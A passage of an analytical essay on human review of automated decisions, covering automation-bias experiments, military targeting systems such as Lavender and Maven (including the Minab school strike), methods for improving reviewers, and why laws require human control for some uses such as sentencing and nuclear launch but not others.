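In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both accidents in part to failures in the system's tracking and identification of aircraft and to a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

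Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew, trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as it flew on.

The crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, made the opposite mistake in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A rule telling crews to trust their computers less might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. Inquiries like these can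 establish how a check failed but not how often it fails, because nobody investigates the thousands of aircraft that crews correctly left alone.

Experiments can measure how often people change their decisions after receiving advice, but they are less realistic than actual use. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. This is only an indirect measure of automation bias, because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake.

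Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. The cadets also responded to information about testing roughly as an army would want, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing.

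Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include trials in which people's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

The comparison with the public is weaker evidence in the cadets' favor than it seems. In practice rounds the public got 52% right, close to chance, while the cadets got 77%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the design cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of person who goes there or from the three years between the two surveys. Nobody in either group was tired, frightened or hours into a night of judging targets.

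### Lavender

The best-known reports about rushed approval concern Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that a check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

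If that is accurate, the check could remove a woman whom the software had mistaken for a militant, but it could not remove any men. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the early accounts of officers making decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the military's records. Interviews with six people can show that some officers decided this quickly, but not how many did or how often they refused a target. If the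 later account is right, giving each analyst more time would have changed little, because the problem was the threshold for uncertainty that senior officers had set.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps staff pick targets, and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. One strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182.

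American officials have told several news organisations that the strike was American and that the target data was out of date. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to The Decoder, an analyst noted in 2019 that it had changed, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that commanders also bypassed warnings, "for 'expediency'", that data on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such data as a failure to meet IHL's requirement to take all feasible precautions.

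The part AI played is much less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's sources also said an internal review blamed the old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (cited in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

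On these accounts, an officer who looked carefully at the target file would have seen the same outdated entry as the software. To catch the error, the officer needed information from outside the file, such as the analyst's note or a recent photograph. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images a targeter receives are "just the start". The bypassed warnings were a different failure from automation bias, because people with full authority chose to ignore a sign that the data might be wrong.

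The number of staff matters too. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would get 29 minutes of staff time, compared with 48 hours if 2,000 people did the work. But some of the Iranian targets came from lists drawn up beforehand, as a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) notes, so the military had more than a day to check them.

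One terrible mistake cannot show whether Maven made mistakes more or less common. That would require counts of wrongly chosen targets with and without the system, and the Pentagon has published neither. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) tried to compare harm to civilians in Somalia before and after American forces began using Maven's image recognition there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there that year and was attacking more often, so the comparison cannot isolate the software's effect.

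Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A person made this decision too, but nobody would have considered the vehicle without the software.

### What improves review

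Researchers have tested several ways to make reviewers better, though mostly outside courts and warfare. One is to have people **decide before they see the output**. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three groups were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who were simply shown explanations. But people liked these designs less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy hard thinking.

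In the trial by Everett and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the model's answer first. When the machine is more accurate than the person, answering first may just lead people to defend their own mistakes. The West Point experiment doesn't show whether answering first makes a difference, because everyone in it answered first.

**Planted errors** address a different problem, people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer of a very accurate system also sees errors rarely. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags partly for this reason. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that short bursts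 of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced the misses. But rarity had mainly changed how readily people said a target was present, so measures that reduce misses can also produce more false alarms, which means that c and r in the formula for review may rise together.

Planted cases are also the most direct way to measure c and r. If a court or hospital plants 100 known errors in a reviewer's work and 60 are caught, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Wrong reversals are rarer and take more cases to measure. An auditor would need about 1,100 decisions known to be right to measure a 3% rate to within one percentage point. A large insurer could do that in a few weeks. An army could do it in exercises if it was willing to record how often its officers approve strikes they should reject, such as a strike on a school.

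**Workload limits** have some support from evidence on medical work done without AI. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to roughly 27%. American law already limits technicians who examine cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours. Lawmakers could set a similar limit for doctors who review insurers' refusals, since the time a doctor spends on each file is easier to audit than the doctor's state of mind.

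The most promising approach is **control set before deployment**, in which someone decides in advance which cases a person will review. Suppose the system from the opening example can mark 200 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and those 200 contain 40 of the 50 errors. If the middling reviewer checks only those 200, they correct 24 errors and wrongly reverse about five correct decisions. That leaves about 31 errors, compared with 48 when the reviewer checks all 1,000 decisions. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, sorted its scans in a similar way, with good results.

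In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the better results, because experiments that do so may differ in other ways. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear gain.

Sorting cases by doubt works only if the doubtful ones include most of the errors. A system can't always detect its own errors, but some warning signs are simple, such as the age of an image. The imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old. Targeting software could withhold any building whose latest image is more than a year old until someone has examined a new one, and could require a named officer to record the reason for any exception. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify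 intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Central Command has not published any measurement of whether the new checks catch more errors.

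## Why these uses and not others

Careful human review takes staff and time, so a government has to choose where to require it. Many governments say they want it in war, sentencing and critical healthcare, but they let machines do other things that can kill or ruin people. Driverless taxis, for example, carry passengers through several American cities.

Six features might explain the choice of these uses: how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, whether the state imposes it by force, whether people disagree about what a right decision is, whether the person affected can refuse, and whether the machine's reliability is in doubt. Several are among the factors in Article 7 of the EU AI Act. If one of them were the real reason, it would distinguish the uses that laws reserve for people from all others.

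### The rules for five other machines

American states decide whether a car needs a human driver, and California gives permits to companies that run driverless taxis. Since 2021 Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, with a supervisor who can switch a vehicle off remotely but does not drive it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which is not yet fully in force, allows a car to operate without a human driver if it is at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and a company is responsible for how it drives.

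Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with **automatic ground-collision avoidance**. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment it can prevent a crash, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override the software but does not have to approve the manoeuvre, which a pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn could not do.

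The clearest demand for human control concerns nuclear launch. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser said in *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command system.

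A month later the United States adopted a related policy in law. The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The same section welcomes AI in early warning networks, so a president could still decide on the basis of a machine's alarm. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 goes further and would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, although a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed doing so, the Arms Control Association reports. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National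 Defense Authorization*.

Rules on **refusing welfare** vary by country. German social law lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine unless the case calls for an official. Canada's federal directive requires a person only for systems in its top two impact levels.

**Credit scoring** can be fully automated in the United States, where a lender may refuse a loan without human review if it tells the applicant the main reasons. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling applied the limits on automated decisions to decisive scores, and a refused applicant can usually ask for a person to review the refusal.

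### Severity and irreversibility

The severity of the possible harm does not explain why these uses require human control and others do not. A faulty car or collision-avoidance system can kill, yet nobody has to approve what either does, but a judge must sentence even a shoplifter who will only get a small fine.

Irreversibility does not explain the choice of these three uses either. A death on the road is as final as one on a battlefield, and an appeal court can at least shorten a prison sentence. Irreversibility does affect when human control is needed. An official can correct a wrongly refused loan later, but a person has to exercise control over a missile before it lands. If delay is itself fatal, as it is for an unconscious pilot or a patient in cardiac arrest, irreversibility is a reason not to wait for human approval.

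### Force and refusal

State coercion fits much better. It covers war, punishment and nuclear launch, and leaves out private cars, lenders and most medicine. A state that uses force on people arguably owes them an official who will answer for it.

States already automate some uses of force. Speed cameras lead to fines for millions of drivers with little or no human judgement, though drivers can go to court. Ships' guns fire automatically at incoming missiles. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a clause in a US defence bill that makes missile-defence engagement an "inherently governmental function". The clause prevents contractors from making the decision to engage, but it may still allow software to make it.

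Some cases also differ in whether the affected person can refuse. A defendant cannot decline to be sentenced, whereas a pilot can switch off the collision software. A loan applicant can try another lender, although this helps little if every lender buys the same score. Pedestrians fit this distinction poorly because they never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. Welfare claimants also fit it poorly, because they have nowhere else to go and many laws still let a machine turn them down.

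Criminal sentencing and autonomous weapons seem to differ from driverless cars in the purpose of the decision. A driverless car puts everyone nearby at a small risk, but its maker wants none of them hurt. A criminal sentence or a military strike harms someone on purpose, so even a system that works perfectly gives a person reason to demand an explanation.

### Disputed answers and doubtful machines

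Everyone agrees that an aircraft should avoid crashing into a mountain, but people disagree about how long a burglar should spend in prison, how many civilian deaths a military advantage can justify, and whether to answer a nuclear attack in kind. General administrative law in Germany reflects this difference by letting a machine issue a decision alone only if a statute allows it and the official would have had no discretion.

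People can also settle a dispute in advance and have software apply the result. American transplant authorities rank patients for kidneys this way, using a formula that committees argued over for years. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which most participants still wanted a human to make the final decision, even where they thought AI was useful. Some valued the subjectivity of human decisions, which others hoped AI would remove.

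Doubts about reliability explain much of the caution about weapons, but the rules for other uses do not follow reliability. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud, often with no person involved. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Driverless cars have a better record. Waymo, an American taxi company, reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries in 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road.

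There is no track record for nuclear launch decisions. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. This is a good reason for caution, but one case is not enough to estimate an error rate for officers or machines.

| Use | Severe | Irreversible | State force | Disputed answer | Cannot refuse | Reliability in doubt | Must a person decide? |
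|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | No general treaty rule |
| Sentencing | Usually | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent care | Yes | Often | No | Rarely | Often | Varies | Sometimes |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Pedestrians | Less than before | No, where permitted |
| Collision avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Little | No |
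| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by US policy |
| Welfare refusal | Often | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Varies | Varies by country |
| Credit scoring | Sometimes | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Partly | Varies | Not in the US; often on request in the EU |

No other column matches the last one. Autonomous weapons are the most striking mismatch, because they share nearly every feature of nuclear launch but are subject to a much weaker rule.

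### What the public accepts

Public opinion might explain the parts of the list that the criteria do not. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine online studies with American and Canadian participants. In most of them, some participants read about a human making a decision and others about a machine, then rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to have the job.

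| Decision | Participants recruited | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery that succeeds | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People objected to machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, and the objection was partly explained by a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. But the preference for a human over a machine was about as strong for driving as for parole, and stronger than for the drone strike. The stories differed too much for an exact comparison, but nobody could have predicted from these results that governments would go on to permit driverless cars while keeping human judges.

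Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test ordinary decisions with no moral content, so people's aversion to machines making moral decisions may not be specific to morality. In a later study of 2,604 people, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that people expect artificial advisers to be more willing than humans to sacrifice one person to save several, and distrust advisers who reason that way. People may therefore object partly to the choices they expect machines to make. But this cannot fully explain the aversion, because Bigman and Gray's participants objected even when the machine chose the same surgery as the doctor.

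People can prefer a machine if someone else has already made the moral choice. Across five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, found that consumers rated AI above humans at upholding existing rules, because they thought it had no ulterior motives. This finding fits speed cameras and kidney formulas better than sentencing. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* describes another exception. When respecting a patient's wishes means disobeying orders, people may accept the disobedience more readily from a robot than from a human.

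The widest comparison of uses comes from Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. They recruited 600 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and kept the answers of 589. Each person rated 12 of 100 uses and treatments of AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so about 70 people judged each one.

Nuclear launch scored lowest at 1.31, followed by conventional strikes at 1.34. Sentencing without human review scored 1.85 and robot surgery with no doctor present 1.90. Driverless cars reached 3.43, benefits decisions 3.59 and emergency triage 3.75. Risk cannot explain this order, because 94% of raters called driverless cars risky, the same share as for nuclear launch. Wording may explain some of it, because the sentencing question ruled out human review, while the triage question only mentioned "using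 AI", which a respondent could read as AI working alongside a nurse.

Ratings of risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together predicted 91% of the variation between uses, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone. But people who dislike a use may simply rate it badly on every quality. When the researchers corrected for this, the five qualities predicted 47% of the variation.

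Opinion about courts is more divided than these averages suggest. In a 2018 Pew survey cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 42% of Americans found risk scores for parole acceptable and 56% did not. The same review describes a 2024 study in which Americans generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Legislators who keep human judges because the public trusts them should consider how that trust differs between groups.

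Unpopularity alone is not enough to justify a law either. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents disliked the idea of a romantic relationship with a robot (1.89) about as much as they disliked the idea of a machine sentencing criminals.

### One principle, several reasons or an accident

The most promising single principle would require a person to decide when the state deliberately harms someone who cannot refuse and the question being decided has no agreed answer. This covers punishment, nuclear launch and attacks on people, but not cars, collision avoidance or credit. It would also cover some deportations. It does not cover ordinary medicine, so anyone who adopts it has to drop the requirement for a clinician's approval or defend it on other grounds.

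Several overlapping reasons explain these uses better than a single reason does. A judge is needed because punishment is coercive and its proper amount is disputed. A commander is needed for both of those reasons and because nobody has shown that the weapon is reliable. In medicine, a clinician is useful mainly while the software is unproven or lacks information, and a patient refused payment can separately object that they had no choice. A defender with six reasons can justify any list after the fact, so the account is useful only if it also shows where a requirement is missing or unnecessary. It supports requiring human decisions on discretionary welfare refusals, which many laws don't do, and gives little support to requiring a doctor to approve every insulin dose.

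History explains those mismatches. Judges and doctors had legal control of their work long before computers, and both professions have an interest in keeping it. Loan officers never had a comparable legal monopoly. Military need matters too. The Senate draft bans AI from launching nuclear weapons but calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over other autonomous weapons, though the public dislikes both almost equally. This is probably because no president wants to let AI launch nuclear weapons, whereas armies expect to need autonomous drones.

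A rule that arose by accident may still be supported by good reasons, as the judge's role is. Overlapping reasons therefore best justify human control, while history and interests better explain why the actual list of uses differs from what those reasons support.

### When the requirement should lapse

A human check that exists only to catch errors should end once the machine does better without it. If errors could cause severe or irreversible harm, there should first be stronger proof that the machine does better. Once that proof exists, the severity of the harm is a reason to remove the check, because each extra mistake a person makes does more harm.

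A computer's accuracy does not by itself give patients a choice about who decides their treatment, but a hospital could offer them one. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide on a risky operation. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer. When the computer succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor still 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% preferred a doctor who failed five times as often. Patients are entitled to make that choice for themselves but not for other people. In another version, each participant saw only one decision-maker, and a higher success rate made no significant difference, so patients would need to see both success rates side by side.

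Accuracy cannot justify ending the requirement for human control where people dispute the right answer. The requirement could end if a legislature settled the dispute in a rule, as with kidney allocation, and people could still challenge the result. Until then, keeping a person in charge does not guarantee independent judgement. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) tested people on 18 moral dilemmas and found that AI advice with reasons swayed them about as much as human social pressure did. No accuracy result would resolve the objection based on dignity or meet the demand that someone be accountable for state force, though a minister could be accountable for a whole system.

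Proof is also much easier to get for some uses than others. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million). A large taxi company can drive that far, and it can compare rates of injury crashes sooner because they are more common. An army cannot collect comparable evidence in a war where it rarely learns who its strikes killed, and nobody should try to collect it for nuclear launch.

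Politicians may keep a human check long after the evidence favours removing it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A minister who removes a check and then sees a patient die will face more anger than one who keeps a check that causes ten deaths a year. A legislature could reduce this pressure by setting a test in advance, with a review date, a required error rate, and a comparison on real cases between the machine alone and the machine with a reviewer. The result would apply only to the version of the software tested, so the reviewer should return after a major update until someone repeats the comparison.
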